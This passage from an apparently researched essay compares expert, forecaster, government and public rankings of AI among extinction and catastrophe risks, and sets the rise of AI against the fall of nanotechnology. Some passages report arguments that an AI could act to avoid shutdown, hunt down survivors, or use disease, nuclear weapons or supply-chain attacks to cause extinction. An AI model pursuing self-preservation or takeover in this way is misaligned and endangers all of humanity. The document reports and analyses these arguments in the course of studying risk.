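| Engineered disease | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural disease | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural events | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 16.67% | 9.05% | 1% |

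The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first as a cause of mass death and AI first as a cause of extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI ranked first for extinction because a machine could deliberately hunt down survivors, which a nuclear winter cannot do.

They agreed with Ord that AI was the most likely cause of the worst outcome. But Ord thought AI was 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while they thought it was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because a catastrophe in Ord's sense can leave people alive.

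The superforecasters' ranking also depended heavily on the date.

| Cause of extinction | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Natural events other than disease | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

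For 2030, superforecasters thought AI less likely to end humanity than an asteroid or some other natural event. For 2050 they put it first.

The institute also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and, if nobody were yet spending anything on these dangers, $50 billion. AI received the largest share every time with one exception. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the most out of the $50 billion and AI the second most. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear war deserved more money in total but that AI was underfunded at the time. The same distinction between the size of a danger and the best use of the next dollar separated King from the economists in Copenhagen.

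### Why the AI experts were more worried

The AI experts put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, eight times the superforecasters' figure. They gave a 12% chance of AI causing a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which is more than the superforecasters gave for such a disaster from all causes together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

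One possible explanation is that the experts expected powerful AI sooner. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as AI that can cheaply and completely replace human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly. The first row below gives the earlier forecasts of those who answered this survey.

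| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

When asked to assume AGI, both groups gave higher answers, but the gap between them only narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold, so disagreement about when AGI would arrive explains little of it. The gap for 2200 is just over twofold. The superforecasters seem to have thought that a disaster would come much longer after AGI, or that people would have more time to prevent it.

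The later question also left the cause of extinction unspecified. Hadshar treats the answers as estimates of the risk from AI, but the superforecasters had already put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, without assuming AGI. Their estimate for AI alone may therefore have risen less than it appears to in the table.

In the teams' written arguments, sceptics also said it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and a machine would gain little by finding them. They expected people to defend themselves and governments to keep AI away from critical systems. Those who were more worried replied that a machine might act first to avoid being shut down, or might use up resources that people need to live. They said it could use engineered disease, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. Most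 of these arguments concern assumptions that Bostrom's short 2002 entry left open, especially whether anybody could stop the machine in time.

About 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This could have raised the experts' estimates. But people who have good reasons to fear AI are also more likely to study it, so the difference in attendance cannot show who was right.

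Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict other people's answers, does not settle the matter either. Participants who scored better tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but that group had only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

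The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. All the concerned participants were experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

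Estimates of such small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

### Surveys that ask only about AI

The best-known figures on AI risk come from much larger surveys that mention no other danger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, all of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The main risk question is how likely further progress in AI is to wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered in 2023 gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%.

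AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new median as 10% and the average as 18.3%.

Opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. The average rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If slightly more than 1% of respondents had instead answered below 10%, the median would have fallen below 10% too.

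These numbers don't show how AI ranks against other dangers. A researcher who answers 10% may think an engineered pandemic is even more dangerous, or a hundred times less dangerous, and the survey doesn't show which. Readers also can't compare the 10% with another study's figure for nuclear war, because the survey question has no end date and includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Ord's estimate for AI was also 10%, but it covered only one century.

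The sample also has limits. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate) and analysed 1,580 of them. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew names from. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". That is a little too strong, since most of the researchers rejected the view that the risk is negligible, but the median is a poor summary of opinions that differ so much.

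Self-selection can change the average answer much more. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question before the discussion began. Their average was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' average in 2023.

Some newer studies compare dangers from AI with one another. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a project at MIT in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 such dangers in late 2025, using the Delphi method with three rounds of answers. They rated 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They most often named AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks among their three greatest concerns, followed by the centralisation of power.

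The MIT study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The $100 billion threshold is about five times the cybercrime losses the FBI recorded in 2025. The study is therefore comparable to the 2008 poll's question about a million deaths, where AI ranked low, and not to the questions about extinction.

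Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. The sample is small, and this poll did not compare AI with other dangers either.

### The newest comparison

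The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every few months. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) groups the 277 experts who replied in one early round by background: 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

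Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. One question covered catastrophes from any cause, and another covered those that AI causes directly. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table compares the results, from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, with those of the AI experts in 2022, who answered with the same 10% threshold.

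| AI catastrophe by | Experts in 2026, slow progress | Experts in 2026, rapid progress | AI experts in 2022, no scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 12% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk separately for each respondent, which avoids the error of dividing one group median by another. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. A 67% share is larger than that of all other dangers combined, so AI ranks first. With a 30% share, AI could still rank first if nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers split the remainder fairly evenly, or it could rank second.

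The experts also disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe from AI. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others regarded the main alternatives as substantial risks in their own right. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, Rees would have called that bioterror, while some of the panel would call it an AI catastrophe. AI's share of the total can therefore rise because people reclassify an old danger, even if nobody thinks the world has become less safe.

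The table shows no increase in the experts' estimates since 2022, although AI became far more capable in those four years. The comparison is rough because the 2026 panel includes many economists and policy researchers, who may be less worried about AI than the specialists of 2022 were. The change of panel could therefore hide a rise among similar people. By its eighth wave, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute had repeated only one question, which was about AI's effect on society by 2040.

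Expectations about capability have changed more clearly. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. AI Impacts also asks when it will be possible to automate every occupation, and the answer in 2024 was 2098. The two questions seem nearly equivalent, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year gap.

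Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts when asked about a smaller AI disaster. In 2026 the institute asked both groups for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert 62%.

### Does missing AI's progress discredit the low estimates?

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, said he had also expected too little. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems,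 by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

AI seems to have advanced faster in mathematics than most experts expected. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

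The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern when it scored its own 2022 tournament in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four of them concerned AI's results in tests and competitions. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

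Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters may tend to expect slow change, which helped their forecasts on hydrogen but hurt them on AI. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores do not show whose view of extinction to trust.

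Todd's evidence is about what AI can do, but forecasting a catastrophe also requires judging what capable AI will do to people and how well they will defend themselves. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 when they assumed AGI by 2070, which gives some idea of how much the mistake about capability matters. A superforecaster who fully corrected their view of AI's progress, but kept their view of its dangers, would therefore put the risk at about 1%, still far below the experts' 6%.

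A correction to their view of AI's progress could easily have reversed their ranking, even if their estimates had stayed low. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing mass death and AI a 2.13% chance, so AI would have ranked first if their estimate for it had been nearly twice as high. When they assumed AGI, their estimates of extinction risk more than quadrupled, although some of that increase may have had other causes.

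There are also reasons to trust their judgement of harm less. Panel members on both sides agreed in 2026 that faster progress raises the danger because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, so a person who expects slow progress will probably also be too confident about the defences. Expecting the future to resemble the past may also affect both kinds of forecast. In the tournament, an algorithm that always predicted no change beat most individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. That method would miss the first catastrophe, however well it had scored until then.

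Better AI has so far changed the world less than the test scores might suggest. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or total economic output by now. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would be a much larger effect than either. The sceptics' strongest arguments, about remote populations and the difficulty of killing everyone, do not depend on how soon AI masters mathematics. The superforecasters' figures for the near future, such as 0.0001% for extinction by 2030, relied heavily on AI staying weak, so Todd's findings are a good reason to discard them. The findings are a weaker reason to adopt the experts' figures for 2100.

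### AI's rank from 2002 to 2026

AI was already joint first among extinction risks in 2008, so it had little room to rise in later studies. Its rise is clearer among disasters that would leave most people alive. The newer threshold for these disasters is the death of 10% of humanity. The closest match from 2008 is the question about a billion deaths, which was about 15% of the population at the time. Different people answered each time, so part of the rise may reflect who took part.

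| Year | Who judged | Outcome | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bostrom | Sudden end of intelligent life from Earth, no time limit | 4th of 11 |
| 2008 | Participants at the Oxford conference | Extinction before 2100 | Joint 1st of 8 |
| 2008 | Participants at the Oxford conference | At least 1 billion dead before 2100 | Joint 5th of 8 |
| 2015 | Global Challenges | Extinction or permanent collapse, mostly within 100 years | Not ranked |
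| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 1st |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 1st |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Over 10% of humanity dead, by 2100 | 2nd, after nuclear weapons |
| 2016–2024 | AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no time limit | None, since the question covers only AI |
| 2026 | LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | Over 10% of humanity dead, by 2100 | 1st, with about two-thirds of the total risk |
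| 2026 | LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | Over 10% of humanity dead, by 2100 | Uncertain, with about 30% of the total risk |

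## Where do governments, institutions and the public place AI now?

Most official lists of global dangers now include AI, usually below war, climate change or economic trouble. In the World Economic Forum's latest survey, AI ranked 30th of 33 risks over the next two years but fifth over the next ten. Officials also tend to write about different AI dangers than Bostrom or Posner did: mostly lost jobs, false information, cyberattacks and weapons, and less often a machine that nobody can control.

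### Three questions, three ranks

The World Economic Forum surveyed 1,302 people between 12 August and 22 September 2025 for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). About 38% worked in business, 24% in universities and 10% in government. The Forum asked them about the same 33 risks in three ways.

| Question | AI's place | Risks ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| Which one risk is most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026? | 8th, with 4% of answers | Economic conflict between states (18%), armed conflict (14%), extreme weather (8%) and four others |
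| How severe will each risk's impact be over two years, from 1 to 7? | 30th, with an average of 3.50 | Nearly all, led by economic conflict between states |
| How severe will it be over ten years? | 5th, with an average of 5.28 | Extreme weather, loss of biodiversity, critical change to the Earth's systems, false information |

AI ranked eighth for 2026 but 30th for the two-year period that includes it because the rankings were calculated differently. The first question let each person name only one risk, so about 50 people were enough to put AI eighth. The second averaged everyone's scores, and most people evidently expected AI to do little harm so soon. A small group that is very worried about AI can raise its place in the first ranking without much effect on the second.

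AI's rise from 30th to fifth is the largest of any risk between the two periods. Over ten years, AI ranks ahead of armed conflict, infectious disease, and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, none of which made the top ten. The 2025 edition showed a similar pattern. The National (2025) reported that AI ranked low among people's worries but was one of the risks that climbed most over the longer period.

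These respondents, however, were rating a broader risk than extinction. The Forum defines it as "negative consequences" of AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, which could cover anything from a biased hiring program to human extinction. In its press release, the Forum linked the rise to anxiety about "labour markets, societies and security".

The Forum's chapter on AI starts with jobs. It cites one forecast that AI and other changes will create 170 million jobs by 2030 and remove 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. Another forecast is that AI will eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. The chapter then discusses people who lose their sense of purpose, and military mistakes. For example, an automated warning system might misread a missile test and set off another country's automated defences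 before any leader could step in.

The chapter does discuss loss of control, which it calls the "ultimate threat" to societies, but it describes a slow transfer of power in which machines take over one function after another until people have little influence left. This resembles the passage by Kaczynski that troubled Joy and the willing handover that Leslie expected. Unlike Yudkowsky's scenario, it does not require a sudden jump in ability.

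AI's rank also depends on how the list divides harms into entries. False information, cyberattacks and unemployment each have their own entry. The Forum's definition of unemployment includes jobs lost to automation. A respondent who fears AI-made propaganda might give a high score to false information and a middling one to AI. A single entry for everything AI makes worse might have ranked higher, but it would have been even harder to interpret.

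The Forum also asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 countries which five risks most threatened their own country over the next two years. AI ranked first in three countries and among the top five in 20. In Belgium, for instance, it came fifth, behind an economic downturn, unemployment, declining health and poor public services.

### The United Nations survey

The UN panel of 2004 left AI out of its six groups of threats. Between February and May 2024, the UN surveyed governments, companies, charities and academics in 136 countries for its *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025), which used 1,111 of the answers.

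The entry covering AI and other "frontier technologies" ranked 17th of 28 risks by importance, which combines how likely people thought a risk was to harm much of humanity by 2050 with how severe they thought the harm would be. Failure to act on climate change came first with 37.2 points, large-scale war tenth with 32.6 and a new pandemic 12th with 32.1. The AI entry scored 31.0, a tenth of a point behind weapons of mass destruction. Scores in the middle of the list are so close that 17th place is only a rough guide.

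The United Nations asked respondents when each risk would begin to do significant harm to a large part of humanity. For AI, 42% chose the next one to seven years, a larger share than for any other risk. A new pandemic was second, with 41%. These shares do not show which risk people thought would do the most harm in those years, because respondents could choose only one period for each risk. For example, 84% said that false information was already doing such harm, which left at most 16% to choose a later period.

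Respondents in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia ranked AI among the ten most important risks, but those in Europe and North America did not. The samples from the first two regions were small, with 90 and 71 people.

The United Nations also asked how well international institutions could identify, reduce and respond to each risk. AI scored 4.1 out of 7, slightly below the average of 4.3. The UN counted AI among 11 "global vulnerabilities" because respondents considered it both important and poorly prepared for. Large-scale war is not in that group. AI therefore ranks higher when risks are judged by how much still needs doing than when they are judged by the size of the danger.

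Here too, "AI" mostly refers to social harms. The definition lists inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples, and includes no mention of machines escaping control. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, raised similar concerns when the UN launched a separate report on AI in 2026. He warned that in places without the right institutions and skills, AI can displace workers, widen inequality and leave communities dependent on systems designed without them in mind (UN News, 2026).

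### The Doomsday Clock

In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. In 1991 it stood at 17 minutes. The board that sets the clock does not calculate the time from probabilities or publish how much each danger contributes, so nobody can work out AI's share.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) discusses nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and AI in that order, which gives a rough idea of where it places AI. The biological section includes "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade the normal limits on growth and spread through every ecosystem. The Bulletin's board calls this a potential threat to all life on Earth. It doesn't describe AI that way, but it does include AI's "potential threat" in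 a list of apocalyptic dangers.

It mostly discusses how AI could make older dangers worse. AI might help somebody design a new pathogen, and might spread so much false information that societies can no longer deal with nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. In a longer section on technology, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* adds that officers might depend too heavily on AI when advising on the use of nuclear weapons, even if a human makes the final decision. It contains no scenario in which a machine pursues its own goals against human wishes.

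### Britain's two lists

The British government separates sudden emergencies from slower, "chronic" risks. Its National Risk Register gives the likelihood and impact of the most serious emergencies so that planners can prepare for them. Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* reports that the 2023 register classed AI as a chronic risk.

Since July 2025, the UK Government has covered chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which groups 26 of them under seven themes. AI is one of four risks under technology and cyber security, along with changing cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. Climate change and biodiversity loss are under a different theme. The document arranges risks by subject, so AI's position doesn't indicate whether the government fears it more or less than a pandemic.

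The division suits job losses better than a hostile superintelligence. If Yudkowsky was right that such a machine could overpower everyone within weeks, it would be an emergency, though one preceded by a long period of preparation. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government keeps all its risks under review. In his answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he also mentioned that AI is listed among the chronic risks and that the science and technology department has a separate register of AI risks.

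The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) that summer. Defence Online (2026) reports that the register added seven risks, including interference in democracy and several cyber threats, at a time when AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common.

### The American assessment

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the government to assess the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. This is much closer to the question Bostrom asked. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment, published as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). Baruch Fischhoff, who had asked how Posner could judge spending on risks of unknown size, was one of its peer reviewers.

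RAND studied six dangers and did not rank them. Its summary shows why a ranking would have been difficult.

| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered germs |
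| Climate change | Below 1% for warming of more than 4 °C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | An incomplete geological record |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years | A geological record and telescope surveys |

Among the natural dangers, the chance over 30 years is about 0.2% for a super-eruption and about 0.0003% for such an impact. Willis and colleagues gave no number for AI, so it can't be compared with these. They thought the risk from all four man-made dangers was probably rising, but that nobody could say with confidence by how much in AI's case.

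They also separated two meanings of AI that the other lists tend to mix. A chart comparing the quality of the evidence has one entry for AI's effects on existing risks, which covers AI that worsens nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Another entry is for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", whose goals would conflict with ours. This is the danger on the early lists, and the summary includes "human disempowerment" among its possible results.

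The remedies for AI risk differ from those for natural disasters. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a super-eruption, but governments could issue warnings and evacuate people. For AI, they listed several ways to act beforehand, including pausing development until safety rules are in place, but none for recovering afterwards, because nobody knows what form the disaster would take. That is a reason to work on AI risk early, even for someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

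### The sentence of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Some signatories had worked on other dangers, such as Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter, and Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner.

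The sentence doesn't rank the three dangers or give a probability or date, though people sometimes cite it as if it put AI level with nuclear war. A signatory could think nuclear war ten times as likely as an AI catastrophe and still want governments to make both a priority. The words "such as" leave the list open, so the absence of climate change does not mean that the signatories thought it less serious. The word "extinction" appears only in connection with AI. Pandemics and nuclear war are described as "societal-scale", which many people would accept even if they doubt that either could kill everyone.

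The statement is still clearer than most official lists about which AI risks it covers, because it refers to extinction, which unemployment and propaganda would not cause. It doesn't specify whether the extinction would come from a machine with harmful goals or from people who misuse one. It is useful mainly as evidence that many prominent specialists were prepared to say publicly that the risk deserves attention. It can't show what share of specialists agree, because those who disagreed didn't sign.

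### What the public is asked

Opinion polls that compare threats often leave out AI. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether false information online, the state of the world economy, terrorism, climate change and infectious disease were each a major threat to their country. About seven in ten said false information was. Pew did not include AI in the list, so the results do not show whether people fear it more or less than these five threats.

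Polls that ask only about AI show considerable unease. When Pew surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, half said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Their concerns could be about jobs, privacy or schoolwork. In April 2023, YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults a much more specific question: whether they were concerned that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

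The 46% is the share of people who said they were concerned, so it doesn't show how likely they thought the danger was or how they ranked it against others. Somebody can be concerned about a danger while thinking it very unlikely, and a larger share of the same people might have said they were concerned about nuclear war. When questions ask for a number instead, the answers can change enormously with the wording, as the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament found.

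People are likely to answer "Which danger worries you most?" and "Could this end humanity?" differently without changing their minds. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will end humanity might still name the cost of living as their main worry, because they pay higher prices every week. They would count only towards the economy in a poll that allows one choice, but towards AI in YouGov's poll.

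### Can AI be both fifth and first?

Specialists who put AI first are usually ranking causes of extinction or of mass death by 2100, while the Forum's respondents were rating the severity of all kinds of harm within two or ten years. The two groups disagree little about the short term, since the experts in the 2026 panel also thought an AI catastrophe by 2030 very unlikely.

The Forum's scale also affects the ranking, because its highest score is 7 and human extinction can therefore score only one point more than a disaster rated 6. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 95% chance that AI does moderate harm, rated 4, and a 5% chance that it kills everyone, rated 7. The average is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 7 = 4.15. If the same person is sure that extreme weather will do harm rated 6, weather ranks well above AI, even though they think AI is far more likely to end humanity.

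A combined score such as the UN's has a similar effect. If it multiplies likelihood by severity, a danger that somebody considers very unlikely but extremely severe might get 2 × 7 = 14 points, less than half of the 31 that AI received. So most of the UN's respondents were probably thinking of harms they considered fairly likely, such as misinformation and inequality.

Some real disagreement may remain. Willis and colleagues found little evidence on which to base a probability for AI, while many specialists are willing to give one. Ministers and business leaders may also have heard the specialists' estimates and not believed them. The Forum and the UN never asked their respondents for the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity, so their rankings cannot show how many would accept the specialists' figures.

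## Why did AI rise on the lists while nanotechnology fell?

Nanotechnology fell because nobody built the machines that the early lists described, while AI rose because it improved until officials and the public could see the progress for themselves. This explains fairly well why AI reached government lists when it did, but not why specialists in 2008, when AI could still do very little, rated it as likely as nanotechnology weapons to cause human extinction.

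Warnings about AI and nanotechnology started out together. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology famous, the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened life on Earth. Joy and Bostrom later feared both. An explanation of AI's rise that applies equally well to nanotechnology is therefore incomplete.

### The argument over assemblers

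Drexler's "assembler" was a machine that would build almost anything by guiding molecules into place. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought such a machine was impossible. Rudy Baum (2003) introduced four letters between the two men in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, written for the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

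Smalley had argued in 2001 that a machine that handled atoms one at a time would need many tiny fingers. He said the fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes work without them, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells. His machines would push whole reactive molecules together in the right position.

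Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He wrote that known enzymes work only in water and so cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler's machines worked without water, Smalley argued, they would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his machines would contain no enzymes. He described a desktop-sized factory in which computers control conveyors that carry molecules to positioning devices. In his last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably in such a machine.

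Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle whether assemblers were possible. In the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, a letter from June 2004, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse his central argument about water. The exchange did not prove assemblers impossible, but it made grey goo seem less relevant, because Drexler was now defending a factory with no swarms of roaming, self-copying machines.

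That summer Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They argued that machines that do not copy themselves would make things more simply and efficiently. They still thought runaway replicators were possible in principle, though nobody could build one with the tools of the time. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of grey goo had held back rational debate and drawn attention away from serious issues such as strategic competition.

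This addressed only the fear of an accident. Bostrom had worried more about deliberate misuse, and an army might want self-copying weapons even if manufacturers had no use for self-copying machines.

*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, published by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in July 2004, called for urgent research into a more immediate problem, the effects of very small particles on health and the environment, and for rules to control people's exposure to them. These particles are ordinary materials that might be poisonous. As "nanotechnology" came to mean this kind of product, Drexler started calling his goal "molecular manufacturing". Regulators who worried about nanotechnology after 2004 were probably thinking of a hazard more like asbestos than grey goo.

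### When nanotechnology left the lists

| Year | List | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bostrom's bangs | 1st (misuse) and 6th (accident) | 4th |
| 2007 | World Economic Forum's core risks | Included | Absent |
| 2008 | Oxford poll, extinction | Joint 1st (weapons) and 6th (accident) | Joint 1st |
| 2015 | Global Challenges | Included, not ranked | Included, not ranked |
| 2022 | Superforecasters, extinction | No separate figure | 1st |
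| 2024 | RAND's assessment for the US government | Not among the six dangers | Included, not ranked |

Nanotechnology more likely fell because the technology didn't arrive than because Smalley talked people out of the fear. Five years after his objections, the participants at Oxford still ranked it joint first, and it was on the Global Challenges list seven years after that. The 20 years in which Joy had expected the key breakthrough have passed, and nobody has yet built a working assembler that copies itself. Beard and Torres use self-replicating "nanobots" as an example of a danger that is not urgent, because the technology seems unlikely to arrive in the next few decades.

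By 2021 nanotechnology had largely dropped off the lists. According to Cremer and Kemp, most books and papers on existential risk focused on engineered pandemics, AI, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids.

A long delay is only moderate evidence that a technology will never arrive. AI fell short of its supporters' hopes for about fifty years before it improved quickly, and a critic in 2008 could have dismissed it for the same reason.

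Some of the fear of nanotechnology also appears in discussions of other risks. Bostrom in 2002 and Yudkowsky in 2008 both relied on advanced nanotechnology to explain how a superintelligence could affect the physical world. Current doubts about whether assemblers are possible weaken those scenarios. But people who worry about AI have since described other routes, including engineered disease and attacks on supply chains, so the case for AI as a catastrophic risk no longer depends on nanotechnology. The "mirror life" that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned of in 2026 is much like grey goo made from bacteria.

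### Did progress in AI change people's minds?

The modern period of AI began in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016 a program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced hundreds of millions of people to AI, in November 2022.

All of this came after the 2008 Oxford poll. Its participants must have relied on arguments about what AI might become, because the systems of the time, such as chess programs and spam filters, offered little evidence about the risk.

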